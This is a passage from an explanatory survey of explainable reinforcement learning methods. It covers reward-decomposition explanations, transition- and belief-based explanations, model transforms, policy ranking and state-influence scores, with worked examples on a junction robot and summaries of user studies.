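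Most of the remaining disagreements were about things the model left out, such as a student's interests and career plans. The model's rewards covered only degree requirements, so no explanation based on them could have resolved those disagreements. Khan and colleagues say their method can't justify the reward function or the transition function and can only use them as premises.

Students also kept asking why the recommended courses were better than the ones they preferred, so the researchers extended the program to fill in the same templates for the student's choice. For the robot, this would add that going Right leads to B zero times. The explanation still wouldn't mention the −40 beyond D, although that payoff has the highest responsibility score. The program selects its terms from the outcomes of the recommended action, and the proof uses only the alternative's total.

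### One Q-value for each kind of reward

In 2019, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, developed a method for comparing two actions directly. The designer first splits the reward into meaningful kinds, such as fuel costs and crash penalties, which add up to the total reward. The agent then keeps a separate Q-value for each kind c, and these add up to the ordinary Q-value:

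$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a)$$

To explain why the agent prefers action a₁ to a₂, the program subtracts one set of Q-values from the other:

$$\Delta_c = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$$

Positive differences are reasons for the choice and negative ones are reasons against it. Juozapaitis and colleagues call the full list a reward difference explanation and draw it as a bar chart. (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining reinforcement learning to mere mortals*, tested reward bars on non-experts alongside saliency maps.)

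Suppose a delivery robot takes the corridor rather than the lobby, and the differences are +7 for speed, +3 for energy, +1 for quietness, −5 for safety and −3 for wear. The corridor wins by 3. A list of five reasons is manageable, but some agents have many more. Juozapaitis and colleagues mention one for the video game Dota 2 whose reward had over ten parts. They therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, which has two sets of reasons:

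1. Add up the disadvantages of the chosen action. Here they total 5 + 3 = 8.
2. Find the smallest set of advantages that adds up to more than this. Speed gives only 7, but speed and energy give 10, so these two form the positive set.
3. Take the smallest advantage out of the positive set and add up the rest. Without energy, 7 is left.
4. Find the smallest set of disadvantages that adds up to more than this remainder. Safety gives only 5, but safety and wear give 8, so these two form the negative set.

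The positive set is enough to justify the choice, and the negative set shows why every reason in the positive set is necessary. In this example, the procedure removes only quietness, so the explanation becomes only slightly shorter. Juozapaitis and colleagues say that both sets are empty if the chosen action is better in every respect. But their formula would put one advantage in the positive set, because the set's total must exceed zero and an empty set adds up to zero. A program needs to treat this as a special case.

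Khan's method and this one can give different answers about the same action. If we treat the payoff beyond each cell as a separate kind of reward, the differences between Left and Right are:

| Payoff beyond | Left | Right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −30 | 0 | −30 |
| B | +32 | 0 | +32 |
| C | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| D | 0 | −39.6 | +39.6 |

The disadvantages total 31, and D alone outweighs them. The explanation is now that going Left avoids the likely loss beyond D, and that this matters more than the possible loss beyond A. Khan's method selected B. B and D are both valid proofs that Left is better, but D seems the better answer to "Why Left rather than Right?" because it is the main drawback of going Right.

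Juozapaitis and colleagues also note that Khan's test is stricter and will produce longer explanations, because it gives everything the explanation omits its worst possible value. Their own test uses the disadvantages the agent predicts.

### Making the separate values agree

Someone with a complete model can calculate each Q<sub>c</sub> exactly by following the policy and counting only rewards of type c. An agent that learns by trial and error has to estimate these values, and a poor learning rule can make the explanations wrong.

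Juozapaitis and colleagues use a rule called decomposed reward Q-learning. After each step, the agent finds the next action a⁺ that has the highest total across all kinds of reward. It then moves every Q<sub>c</sub>(s, a) towards the reward it has just received of that kind, plus the discounted value of a⁺:

$$r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s', a^{+}), \qquad a^{+} = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_{c} Q_c(s', a')$$

The values for every kind of reward are therefore based on the same future behaviour. An earlier method, HRA, instead calculates each value as if the agent's next action would be the best one for that kind of reward alone. These futures may be incompatible, so the total can be too high.

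In a small grid game with cliffs, gold and treasure, an agent trained with HRA reached the cell directly below the treasure and then walked into a wall until the game ended. The reason can be seen in its separate values. Taking the treasure would end the game, so the Q-value for gold was higher for any move that kept the game going, even though the agent never went to get the gold. The agent trained with the new rule took the treasure, and its separate values nearly matched the exact ones.

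The researchers proved that their rule converges to the correct separate values when the agent stores them in a table. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but the rule also worked well with them in this game. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues later extended the idea to actor-critic algorithms, which learn a policy alongside their value estimates. A 2026 survey, *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer*, still lists decomposed reward Q-learning among recent advances.

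### Finding a badly specified objective

An F-type explanation did not reveal that an engineer had typed −40 instead of +40 as the reward for the way on from D. A reward explanation that compares the two actions exposes the mistake by showing that the robot went Left because the way on from D has a reward of −40. The engineer knows that the reward should be +40 and can correct it.

This works only for mistakes that affect the decision being explained. If the engineer had typed 100 instead of 10 for the route onward from C, the robot would still go Left and the explanation wouldn't need to include C. The explanation also can't include a reward that the designer forgot, although people may notice that it is missing, as the students did with their career plans.

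Juozapaitis and colleagues found a subtler problem in Lunar Lander, a simulation in which an agent lands a spacecraft. Besides the rewards for landing safely and the penalties for crashing and using fuel, the designers had added shaping rewards, which guide learning by encouraging behaviour such as flying slowly and staying close to the landing pad. The researchers expected the crash penalty to matter most near the ground, but speed and distance to the pad dominated the explanations there and at most other decisions. The agent landed well, so this was not necessarily a fault, but the agent was mostly pursuing rewards meant only to help it learn.

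The separate values also exposed a programming problem. An agent trained with HRA predicted large positive totals for kinds of reward that could only be negative, such as the penalty for speed. The researchers traced this to the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the neural network. It produced small positive errors early in training, which later updates amplified. These errors would have been hard to see in a single combined Q-value.

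Reading the reward function is a poor substitute for this kind of analysis. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), people who train such agents had to choose the better reward function. When they saw only the functions, they chose correctly 65% of the time on average, and 55% of them did no better than chance. When they were given a score for how well each function agreed with a person's ranking of behaviours, the average rose to 93%. The test did not include reward explanations, but it shows that even practitioners struggle to predict what a reward function will lead an agent to do.

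Some objectives contain no mistakes but don't match what the user wants. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) considers a delivery robot that tries to keep its travel time, collisions and intrusions into private areas low. The planner minimises a weighted sum of the three. To explain a route, the program solves the MDP again for each objective, requiring an improvement in that objective. This gives an alternative route that is better in that respect and worse in others. If no such route exists, the program reports that the objective is already at its best value. Otherwise, it fills in a template in which the robot states what the alternative would improve and worsen, and says that the improvement is not worth it. For example, the robot might reject a route that is five minutes shorter because it expects 0.4 more collisions.

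Sukkerd and colleagues tested this on 99 people recruited online. Each person received a list of priorities, expressed as dollar costs, and judged whether the robot's route was the best one for those priorities. Everyone saw the route and its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness, but only half saw the explanations. The odds of a correct judgement were 3.8 times higher with explanations. Converting the published regression into probabilities for a typical participant gives:

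| Robot's priorities | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the person's | 68% | 89% |
| Different | 44% | 75% |

Without explanations, people did worse than chance at recognising when a robot's priorities differed from their own, and they were about as confident as when the priorities matched. The explanations clearly helped, but perhaps mainly by supplying alternative routes whose costs people could add up. Testing a group that saw the alternatives without the robot's reasons would have shown how much the reasons contributed. In real life, people also rarely know what their priorities are worth in dollars.

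### Where the parts of a reward come from

All of these comparisons depend on how the designer splits the reward. When we split the junction robot's reward by cell, we found a trade-off between avoiding D and risking A. If we split it into gains and losses instead, there is no trade-off, because Left has both the higher expected gains (32 against 1) and the lower expected losses (30 against 39.6). The rewards, the Q-values and the action are the same under both splits. The better split is the one whose parts mean something to the listener, which can't be determined mathematically.

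Engineers write many reward functions as a set of named parts, but an existing agent may have learned only from the total. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to read the reward function's code, identify its parts and rewrite the code to return each part separately. It then simulates the agent's future to find how much each part contributes, without retraining the agent. It can also split the total by time step, which *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) does by a different method.

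A second language model checks the rewritten code. An ordinary program could also confirm that the parts add up to the original reward, but not that their names are apt. The simulation is a bigger concern because Kim and colleagues adapted it from a method that follows only the most probable future, which can be badly wrong when outcomes are uncertain. At the junction, the most probable result is a loss of 50 for going Left and a loss of 40 for going Right, so the explanation would make the action that the robot rejected look better. Averaging over many simulated futures would solve this.

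A person can also change the weights of the parts to see which action would then rank highest. *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) lets analysts do this by dividing the value of a player's action into expected amounts of several tactical features and a weight for each. For the delivery robot, doubling the weight of safety would change its difference from −5 to −10, and the corridor's total value would go from 3 above the alternative's to 2 below it. This is quick because it assumes that later behaviour stays the same. A robot that planned with the new weights might act differently further along the route, so the comparison is approximate.

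Knowing the parts of a reward doesn't always reveal what the agent does to earn them. In *TREX*, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) study agents with several objectives, including a simulated running robot that has to balance speed against energy use. They cut recordings of the agent's behaviour into short segments and group similar ones. They train one copy of the agent on all the recordings and other copies that each leave out one group. If leaving out a group lowers speed but saves energy, the behaviour in that group was part of how the agent traded energy for speed. Long leaps, for instance, increase speed but use more energy. This describes patterns of behaviour but doesn't explain any single action.

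Rewards are hardest to explain when they weren't written as separate components, as with a reward model, a neural network that scores a language model's answers. Existing methods usually test such a model for qualities chosen in advance, like correctness and clarity, so they can miss others. *RewardExplainer* (2026) instead compares higher- and lower-scoring answers and proposes differences that might account for the gap, such as a brief explanation before the answer. It then edits answers to add or remove the proposed feature, and keeps the proposal only if the score rises and falls accordingly. This identifies which features the model rewards, but it doesn't fully explain why an agent chose one action over another, because that choice also depends on how likely each action is to earn the reward.

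## Transitions: explaining an action by how likely its outcomes are

A T-type explanation cites the probabilities of an action's outcomes, taken from the transition function. For example, the junction robot does not choose Right because, according to its model, Right has only a 1% chance of leading to the largest reward on the map.

The transition function is the agent's model of the outcomes of its actions, and it may be wrong. An experiment can refute its probabilities but not a reward, because a reward expresses what the designer wants, even if it is badly chosen or mistyped. Suppose Right actually leads to C half the time. Right is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 40 = 30, and the robot gives up 28 on average whenever it goes Left. The sentence "The robot went Left because Right leads to D 99 times in 100" would then give the robot's true reason but make a false claim about the building.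 It would be safer to write that the robot *expects* Right to lead to D.

Someone who knows the building could spot the mistake from such an explanation. The robot might never correct the mistake, even if it updates its probabilities from experience, because it always goes Left and so gets no data on where Right leads.

### The probabilities that would reverse the choice

Let p be the chance that Left leads to A, and q the chance that Right leads to C. The two Q-values are:

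$$Q(\text{Left}) = -50p + 80(1-p) = 80 - 130p$$

$$Q(\text{Right}) = 100q - 40(1-q) = 140q - 40$$

In the robot's model, p is 0.6 and q is 0.01. If we change only one of them, the robot goes Right when p is above about 0.91 or when q is above 0.3. Both changes are possible, so both probabilities are causes of going Left. Nashed and colleagues found the same two causes in the full problem, with responsibility scores of 0.66 for Right's probability and 0.56 for Left's.

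The thresholds also show how wrong the model can be before it leads to the wrong decision. An engineer who suspects that the true chance of reaching C is 5% can leave the model alone, but one who suspects 40% should measure the chance. Two errors that are each too small to change the decision can still change it together. For example, the robot would go Right if p were 0.75 and q were 0.17.

A probability matters only if the outcomes have different values. In another version of the problem, both outcomes of Left give a reward of 80, while D gives 70 and C gives 100. Nashed and colleagues found that only Right's probability was a cause in this version, since Left is worth 80 whatever the probabilities. A T-type explanation therefore relies on rewards that it leaves out. For example, hearing that Right nearly always leads to D doesn't help someone who doesn't know that D is bad.

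### Changing a rule instead of a single probability

Probabilities are harder to vary than rewards because the probabilities of all the results of one action in one state, which form a row of the transition function, must add up to 1. Raising one therefore means lowering another, and with three or more results, the effect depends on which are lowered. Suppose Left led to A 60% of the time, to B 30% of the time, and otherwise to a cell worth nothing. Raising A's chance to 70% would lower the value of Left by 13 if B's chance fell to 20%, but only by 5 if the third cell's chance fell to 0.

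Nashed and colleagues handle this by varying whole rows. The possible rows form a simplex, the set of all lists of non-negative numbers that add up to 1, and their method tries a finite selection of its points. The number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of rows. In steps of 0.1, a row with three results has 66 possible settings, so ten such rows have more than 10<sup>18</sup> combinations. The 972-state robot problem has four actions and therefore 3,888 rows.

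Often, however, many rows follow one rule. In a typical grid world, the robot has the same chance of slipping everywhere. It moves in the intended direction with probability 1 − P(slip), and to each side with probability ½P(slip). Changing P(slip) changes every row at once, and each row still adds up to 1. Varying P(slip) from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 gives only 11 versions of the model to check.

Varying the rule can also reveal a cause that we would miss by varying one row at a time. Suppose a robot can reach its goal along a ledge or by a safe detour. It gets 100 for arriving by the ledge, 90 by the detour and nothing if it falls. The ledge takes five steps, each with a 5% chance of a fall, so it is worth about 77 and the robot takes the detour. If one step were perfectly safe, the ledge would be worth about 81 and the robot would still take the detour. The risk shared by all five steps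 is therefore a cause even though no single step's risk is one on its own, because the robot would take the ledge if the shared risk were below about 2%.

"Because the ledge is slippery" is also much easier to understand than a list of altered rows. But a rule covers only the possibilities its designer thought of. If one patch of floor is icy and the rest is dry, a model with a single probability of slipping for the whole floor can't represent the ice, so the ice can't appear in an explanation from that model.

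### Beliefs about the present and predictions about the future

An MDP agent always knows its current state, but a robot with imperfect sensors may not. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) models this case. The agent keeps a belief, which is a set of probabilities over the possible states, and updates it after each observation.

In *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) generated explanations from a POMDP for a simulated reconnaissance mission. A robot scans eight buildings in a town for danger, and a human teammate then searches each one. Before entering, the person decides whether to wear protective gear, which takes about 30 seconds to put on and another 30 to take off. If the person enters a dangerous building without the gear, they die and the team has to search the whole town again.

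The robot has a sensor for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, a camera that can detect gunmen, and a microphone. It uses their readings to form a belief about whether the building is dangerous. It then predicts the outcomes of calling the building safe or dangerous, and makes the announcement with the higher expected reward.

Wang and colleagues wrote sentence templates for six parts of the model, which the robot fills in as it goes:

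| Part of the POMDP | What the robot can tell its teammate |
|---|---|
| Action | The doctor's office is safe |
| Belief about the state | It is 67% confident of this |
| Transition probabilities | Entering without gear carries a 33% risk of injury |
| Observation | Its sensors have found traces of dangerous chemicals |
| Observation probabilities | Its image processing misses gunmen 30% of the time |
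| Reward | Going in unprotected is dangerous, but the gear costs a little time |

The template for transition probabilities is the only one that gives a T-type explanation, and its number also depends on the robot's belief:

$$P(\text{injury}) = \sum_{s} b(s)\,\Pr(\text{injury} \mid s, \text{no gear})$$

Here b(s) is the probability the robot assigns to state s. A person told only that the total risk is 33% cannot tell whether the robot is 33% sure of a danger that always injures people or certain of a danger that injures people a third of the time. Another scan might be worthwhile in the first case but would be useless in the second.

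### What the explanations did for the team

Although Nashed and colleagues classify this method as T-type, Wang and colleagues did not test the transition template on people. They compared four conditions:

- **No explanation:** the robot only announced whether the building was safe or dangerous.
- **Two sensors:** it added the readings from the weapons sensor and the camera, with advice about the gear.
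- **Three sensors:** it gave the readings from the weapons sensor, the camera and the microphone.
- **Confidence:** it added only how confident it was, such as 78%.

The researchers recruited 220 people online and analysed the results of 202. Each person completed three missions with the same robot. Some had a high-ability robot that was always right. The others had a low-ability robot with a faulty camera, which sometimes missed gunmen and led the robot to call a dangerous building safe. The averages for the low-ability robot were:

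| Measure | No explanation | Two sensors | Three sensors | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability (1–7) | 4.31 | 4.28 | 6.07 | 6.15 |
| Self-rated understanding (1–7) | 3.66 | 4.46 | 5.71 | 5.51 |
| Successful missions | 52.2% | 43.0% | 93.7% | 97.0% |
| Correct decisions about gear | 71.9% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 91.9% |
| Decisions that followed the robot | 74.2% | 77.0% | 81.5% | 84.6% |

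The three-sensor and confidence explanations did significantly better than the other two conditions on every measure except the last, which showed no significant differences. With the high-ability robot, explanations made no significant difference to trust, understanding or performance.

Wang and colleagues think the two-sensor explanations failed because they did not help people decide what to do. Someone who distrusted the camera still didn't know whether there was a gunman inside, whereas the microphone could pick up a suspicious conversation. This is plausible, but the researchers also removed the advice about the gear when they added the microphone.

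It may seem worrying that explanations made people trust an unreliable robot more. But the extra trust seems to have been well placed. A companion paper, *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016), gives the robot's error rate as 16.7%, so someone who always followed the low-ability robot would have been right about 83% of the time. People who received no explanation did worse than that, and people who heard confidence figures did better. If the error rate was the same in every group, we can estimate how people treated good and bad advice:

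| Condition | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 78% | 43% |
| Confidence | 96% | 72% |

The companion paper is probably not a replication, because most of its averages are identical to those in the first paper. Both papers may also be biased, because all 18 people excluded from the larger analysis for incomplete data had been in groups that received explanations. This may have left those groups with more diligent participants.

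People rated their own understanding, so this measure is weaker evidence than their decisions. Those who heard only a confidence figure felt that they understood how the robot made decisions, although the figure contained no information about this. They could use it to judge when to doubt the robot, but not to find out that the camera was broken.

These results are indirect evidence about T-type explanations. In this task, danger always harmed an unprotected person, so 67% confidence that a building was safe implied a 33% risk of injury to anyone unprotected. Stating that risk instead might have helped people just as much. In a task where the same danger can have several results, people could not infer how likely each result was from the robot's confidence about the present alone.

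### Changing the model until the expected action wins

A person who is surprised by an agent may have a different model of the world. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a review of work on robots, warns that explanations drawn from a robot's internal model may be of little use to a non-expert whose own model is very different. Finkelstein, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms*, try to find the difference and use it as the explanation. Their method has four steps:

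1. Record what the observer expected the agent to do in some set of states.
2. Apply a change, or transform, from a prepared list to the model of the environment.
3. Train the agent again in the changed model.
4. If it now acts as the observer expected, give the change as the explanation. Otherwise, try other changes and combinations, starting with the smallest.

In their example, a taxi drives away from its passenger, which puzzles an observer who doesn't know that it needs fuel. The program first lets the taxi drive through walls, but the taxi still drives away. When the program instead lets the taxi move without fuel, the taxi heads straight for the passenger, so the explanation is that it needed fuel.

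The fuel requirement belongs to the transition function, because it determines what happens when the taxi tries to move. Four of the five kinds of transform in the experiments change transitions. One keeps only an action's most likely result, one lets the agent choose among the possible results, one removes a condition for an action, and one ignores some of an action's effects. The fifth kind merges states by ignoring some of their factors, so the method is not purely T-type.

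Suppose an observer expected the junction robot to go Right. The robot would do so if Left always had its most likely result, because Left would then lead to A and be worth −50. It would also go Right if it could choose the result of that action, because it would choose C and get 100. Each of these transforms changes one action, so a method that counts changes cannot choose between them. Either the observer overlooked the chance of reaching B or they thought the robot could count on reaching C, and a system would have to ask them which it was.

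The transforms are also much larger than necessary. The second makes C certain, when a 30% chance would have been enough. A change this large can correct an observer who didn't know that the outcome was uncertain, but it doesn't help one who knows that and has the odds slightly wrong.

Retraining the agent for every change is slow, so Finkelstein and colleagues start from the policy the agent has already learned and update it first in the states that a change affects. They also test changes in groups. If removing every wall makes no difference to the taxi, the program does not remove the walls one by one. In 12 environments, with at most three changes per explanation, the plain search matched the expected behaviour best. In one environment, it took more than seven times as long as the fastest version. The fastest version still achieved 84% in its worst single-agent environment.

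The observers in these experiments were simulated, so the results don't show whether the explanations would help people. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) tested a related method on people. It uses a world model, which is a learned model of how the environment behaves, much like a transition function. Participants had to work out what was causing an agent's problem after someone had moved, removed or obstructed an object. They were right 65% of the time with explanations and 27% without, although the problems came from changed objects rather than wrong probabilities.

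### Whether people can use the numbers

Nashed and colleagues object to Wang's approach because, they say, people are not good at using numerical information about likelihoods and beliefs. They cite a review by Miller, but one of its main findings is that citing probabilities is less effective than citing causes, and that a statistical generalisation is an unsatisfying explanation unless the generalisation's own cause is given. This is a different point, since people might be able to use a number and still find that it explains little.

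The confidence results fit this reading. People made better decisions when they heard a percentage, but they couldn't tell from it what was wrong with the robot. The research on communicating risk that Wang and colleagues summarise is also mixed on the value of numbers. One review found that people prefer to receive probabilities as numbers, for accuracy, but use words to describe them to others. In a study of medical decisions, people did better with percentages than with frequencies such as "2 out of 3", although they said they preferred words. Another study found that people gave numbers less weight when they also had anecdotal evidence.

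Miller's finding also applies less directly to an agent's choice than to an ordinary event. The probability of reaching D is a poor explanation of why a robot ended up there, but it is part of the reason a robot decided not to go Right, because the robot used that probability in its calculation and a different value would have changed the result.

A listener may still reasonably ask why Right is so likely to lead to D. The transition function usually can't be used to explain this, because it contains the probability but not its cause. This is another advantage of varying a rule, since a chance of slipping at least suggests that the floor is the cause. For other probabilities, a designer would have to supply the reason separately, as Elizalde and colleagues did for the purpose of each action in the power plant.

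Words may be enough when the exact probability doesn't matter. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) tested explanations of teams of agents that separated what was certain from what was uncertain. People predicted the team's tasks more accurately with these explanations than with those from a baseline method. The baseline also left out how the agents affected one another, so the distinction between certain and uncertain may not account for all of the improvement. For the junction robot, an explanation in this style might be "Right would almost certainly lead to D, while Left has a fair chance of leading to B." This compares the two actions, as a why-question requires, and leaving out the exact probabilities loses little, because the robot would make the same choice for any chance of C up to 30%.

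Another option is to combine many transitions into one probability that people care about. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes agents that track their probability of reaching a goal and the number of steps it takes. They can then explain choosing one action over another by comparing each action's chance of success. This works only when successes are worth about the same. If success for the junction robot means ending with a gain, its chance is 40% for Left and 1% for Right, which seems a clear reason to go Left. But if going on from C gave a reward of 10,000, Right would be worth 60.4 and the robot would go Right, although that action's chance of success would still be 1%.

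## Future states and values: explaining an action by where it leads

The value of a state reflects both how likely each outcome is and how much it is worth, whereas a chance of success reflects only likelihood. V-type explanations use these values, as in "Left may lead to B, a state worth 80."

An explanation like this stays short however far ahead the agent plans. Suppose the route from B took 30 more steps, each with a small reward or cost and several possible results. An R-type explanation might have to cite dozens of rewards, and a T-type explanation dozens of probabilities, but the value of B would still be one number. For this reason, Nashed and colleagues use values when an agent plans too far ahead, or its actions have too many possible results, for their usual causal analysis.

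A single number also leaves out how much the possible outcomes vary. B would be worth 80 whether it led to a certain payoff of 80 or to an even chance of winning 200 or losing 40, and a listener who cares about risk would want to know which.

### Finding the decisions that matter

Nashed and colleagues cite one work for this type, *Ranking Policy Decisions* by Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020). It ranks states by how much the agent's decisions there affect whether it succeeds, and doesn't use values. Pouget and colleagues suspect that most of a trained agent's decisions hardly matter, because a simple default action, such as repeating the previous one, would do just as well.

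Their method comes from software testing, where it is called spectrum-based fault localisation. A tester runs a program on many inputs and records which statements each run executes. Statements that appear more often in failed runs than in successful ones are the likeliest to contain the bug. For an agent, the procedure is:

1. Choose a default action and a definition of success, such as earning at least a certain reward.
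2. Run the agent many times. Whenever it reaches a new state, replace its policy there with the default action with a fixed probability (20% in most of the experiments), and stick to that choice for the rest of the run.
3. Record whether the run succeeds.
4. For each state, count the successes and failures in which the agent followed its policy there, and those in which it took the default action.
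5. Turn the four counts into a score and rank the states by it.

Pouget and colleagues use four scores from software testing. One of them, Tarantula, can be written for this purpose as:

$$\text{importance} = \frac{k_S}{k_S + k_F}$$

Among the runs that reached the state, k<sub>S</sub> is the share of successful runs in which the agent followed its policy there, and k<sub>F</sub> is the same share for failed runs. Suppose 100 runs reach a state and half of them succeed. If the agent followed its policy there in all 50 successes but only 30 of the failures, the score is 1 / (1 + 0.6) = 0.625. A decision that made no difference would score about 0.5. (The paper prints the bug-finding version, with successes and failures the other way round. Taken literally, that version would rank the most important decisions last.)

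These scores measure correlation, but the program chooses at random where to replace the policy, so the comparison works much like a randomised trial. The main limitation is that the agent also takes default actions in many other states during the same runs, so a decision may matter more or less in these runs than when the agent behaves normally. *Causal policy ranking* (2021) compares the method with a ranking based on causal counterfactuals.

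To test their ranking, Pouget and colleagues built pruned policies, which follow the original policy in the top-ranked states and take the default action everywhere else. They used MiniGrid, where an agent must find the gap in a wall, CartPole, where it balances a pole on a moving cart, and 23 Atari video games. The table shows how much of the original policy some of the pruned policies needed to recover 90% of its performance, and how much was needed when states were restored in random order.

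| Environment | States, ranked | States, random order | Steps, ranked | Steps, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | 49% | 99% | 76% | 98% |
| CartPole | 31% | 65% | 22% | 69% |
| Pong | 21% | 79% | 42% | 78% |
| Breakout | 10% | 100% | 54% | 99% |
| Space Invaders | 30% | 100% | 93% | 100% |

The ranking finds decisions that matter, but the pruned policies are less simple than they may seem, because a few states can account for most of an agent's steps. In Space Invaders, the pruned policy kept the original decisions in 30% of the states but used them for 93% of its steps. Pruned policies reached the 90% level in 17 of the Atari games, and in 13 of those they followed the original policy for more than 80% of their steps.

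In the other six games, they never reached that level. In Boxing, an extreme case, three quarters of the states the agent visited had not come up during the ranking, so it took the default action in all of them. Grouping similar states helps, but the generic grouping the researchers used for Atari was sometimes too crude.

The rankings look sensible. In CartPole, decisions matter most when the pole is close to falling, although it is upright most of the time. In MiniGrid, turning matters more than walking straight, partly because the default action was to repeat the previous one, which already keeps the agent walking straight. With a random default action instead, the pruned policy needed the original policy for 96% of its steps in Pong, up from 42%, and for 61% in CartPole, up from 22%.

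Pouget and colleagues conclude that their findings do not depend on the choice of default action. That seems fair for the general claim that some decisions matter much more than others. For a single decision, though, the default action works like the foil in a why-question, the alternative that the chosen action is compared with, so changing it can change the answer.

They also compared a good CartPole policy with one whose training they had stopped early, which earned about half the reward. The two agreed on 80% of actions in the top tenth of states, but on only about 64% overall. The weaker agent had mostly learned the important decisions, so a developer who checked only those could miss much of what was wrong with it.

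Pouget and colleagues did not test the rankings on people. They cite studies of programmers, one of which found large benefits from similar bug-finding tools. Another found that programmers don't usually work through the ranked list in order. A ranking shows which decisions deserve an explanation but doesn't explain them. It could show that the robot's decision at the junction matters, but not that B is the attraction of going Left or that D is the drawback of going Right.

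### Choosing moments to show

If the agent's Q-values are available, there is a quicker way to find important states. HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that Amir and Amir published in 2018, uses them to choose short clips of an agent's behaviour. *From Actions to Words* (2025) gives its measure of a state's importance as:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \min_a Q^\pi(s,a)$$

If Left and Right are the only options, the importance of the junction is 2 − (−38.6) = 40.6. The program tracks the agent in simulation and keeps a fixed number of states. When it finds a state more important than the least important one kept, it replaces the old state with the new one. It also stores the steps just before and after the new state to give the viewer context. Several of the resulting clips may show nearly the same situation. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV avoids this by comparing each new state with the most similar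 one in the collection.

According to *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), people who watched clips of three Pacman agents with different amounts of training could judge which played better, and HIGHLIGHTS clips helped them more than other summaries did. The same paper argues that large differences in value are too narrow a criterion for explaining behaviour. This criterion tends to select the agent's best moments, and the user studies mostly asked how good the agents seemed.

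Subtracting the lowest Q-value can also give a state high importance when the choice between its sensible actions hardly matters. If three actions are worth 10, 9 and −100, the state's importance is 110, even though the best two are almost equally good. *I Don't Think So* (2021) subtracts the second-highest Q-value instead, which gives 1. This version finds states where only one action is good, rather than every state where a mistake could greatly reduce future reward.

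Both versions depend on the agent's own Q-values. If an agent wrongly believes that a dangerous action is safe, HIGHLIGHTS may miss the danger. Pouget's method could still find it, because it counts what happened in the runs.

### Scoring the states that an action leads to

For a reason in terms of future states, we need to look at where the action may lead. Nashed and colleagues score each possible next state s′ by its influence, meaning the share of the current state's value that it contributes:

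$$I_\pi(s,s') = \frac{T(s,\pi(s),s')\,V^\pi(s')}{V^\pi(s)}$$

The method takes absolute values if all the state values have the same sign, and uses the formula unchanged if some are positive and others negative. It looks further ahead with a beam search, which follows only the most promising branches. The search scores the states that can follow the current one, keeps the m with the most influence, scores the states that can follow those, and continues to a depth of h steps.

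The program then looks for state factors shared by the most influential states and puts them into a sentence template. This makes the explanation more concrete than a value alone. For example, if the robot is at a charging point in all of the most influential states, the explanation can include the charging point. An F-type explanation could include it only if the robot were already there.

In the full robot problem, the most influential route led to the goal worth 80, although the robot was more likely to end up at the loss of 50. The method can therefore identify what makes an action worthwhile, even when a different outcome is more likely.

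The simplified robot gives the same result, but the numbers are strange. B contributes +32 to the junction's value of 2 and A contributes −30, so B has an influence of 16 and A has an influence of −15. These add up to 1, as shares should, but it makes little sense to tell someone that B accounts for 1,600% of the value. Nashed and colleagues say that interpretation becomes "slightly more complex" when values have mixed signs, which understates the problem:

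| Payoff beyond B | Value of the junction | Influence of B | Influence of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2 | 16 | −15 |
| 76 | 0.4 | 76 | −75 |
| 75 | 0 | Undefined | Undefined |
| 70 | −2 | −14 | 15 |

Right is worth −38.6 in every row, so the robot always goes Left. Yet lowering the payoff from 80 to 76 makes B's influence almost five times as large. At 70, the total is negative, so the signs reverse and A becomes the most influential state. The explanation would then be that the robot went Left because it might lose 50. Taking absolute values would not help, because A's 15 is still larger than B's 14. A simple solution is to skip the division and report the contributions, +28 and −30, so a listener can see which state counts in favour of going Left.

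The formula also leaves out the immediate reward and the discount factor. The shares add up to 1 for the simplified robot only because its first step has no reward and its future rewards are not discounted.

Looking further ahead causes another difficulty, because the search compares each state with the one just before it and not with the starting state. A state that is certain to follow an unlikely one can therefore get a high score, even though the agent will probably never reach either. Multiplying the scores along the path would correct this:

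$$I_\pi(s_0,s_1)\times I_\pi(s_1,s_2) = \Pr(s_0 \to s_1 \to s_2)\,\frac{V^\pi(s_2)}{V^\pi(s_0)}$$

The value of the state in the middle cancels out, which leaves the probability of the whole path and the value at its end.

Nashed and colleagues point out that the search looks only for states exactly h steps away, so it may miss an important one on the way. Their example is an action that avoids a bad state nearby and also leads to a good one further off. They suggest saving the states found at every depth. This doesn't help when an action avoids a state completely, because the probability of reaching that state is zero, which makes its influence zero at every depth. D therefore can't appear in the explanation for going Left, although it is the main reason not to go Right. To answer "Why Left rather than Right?", the program would have to score the results of both actions, which would show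 that D contributes −39.6 to Right.

### Why a value cannot simply be changed

Influence measures how much a state contributes to a total, but it doesn't show whether the state's value causes the action. For rewards and transition probabilities, the test is to change a number and solve the model again. That test is hard to apply to state values because the Bellman equation already determines them.

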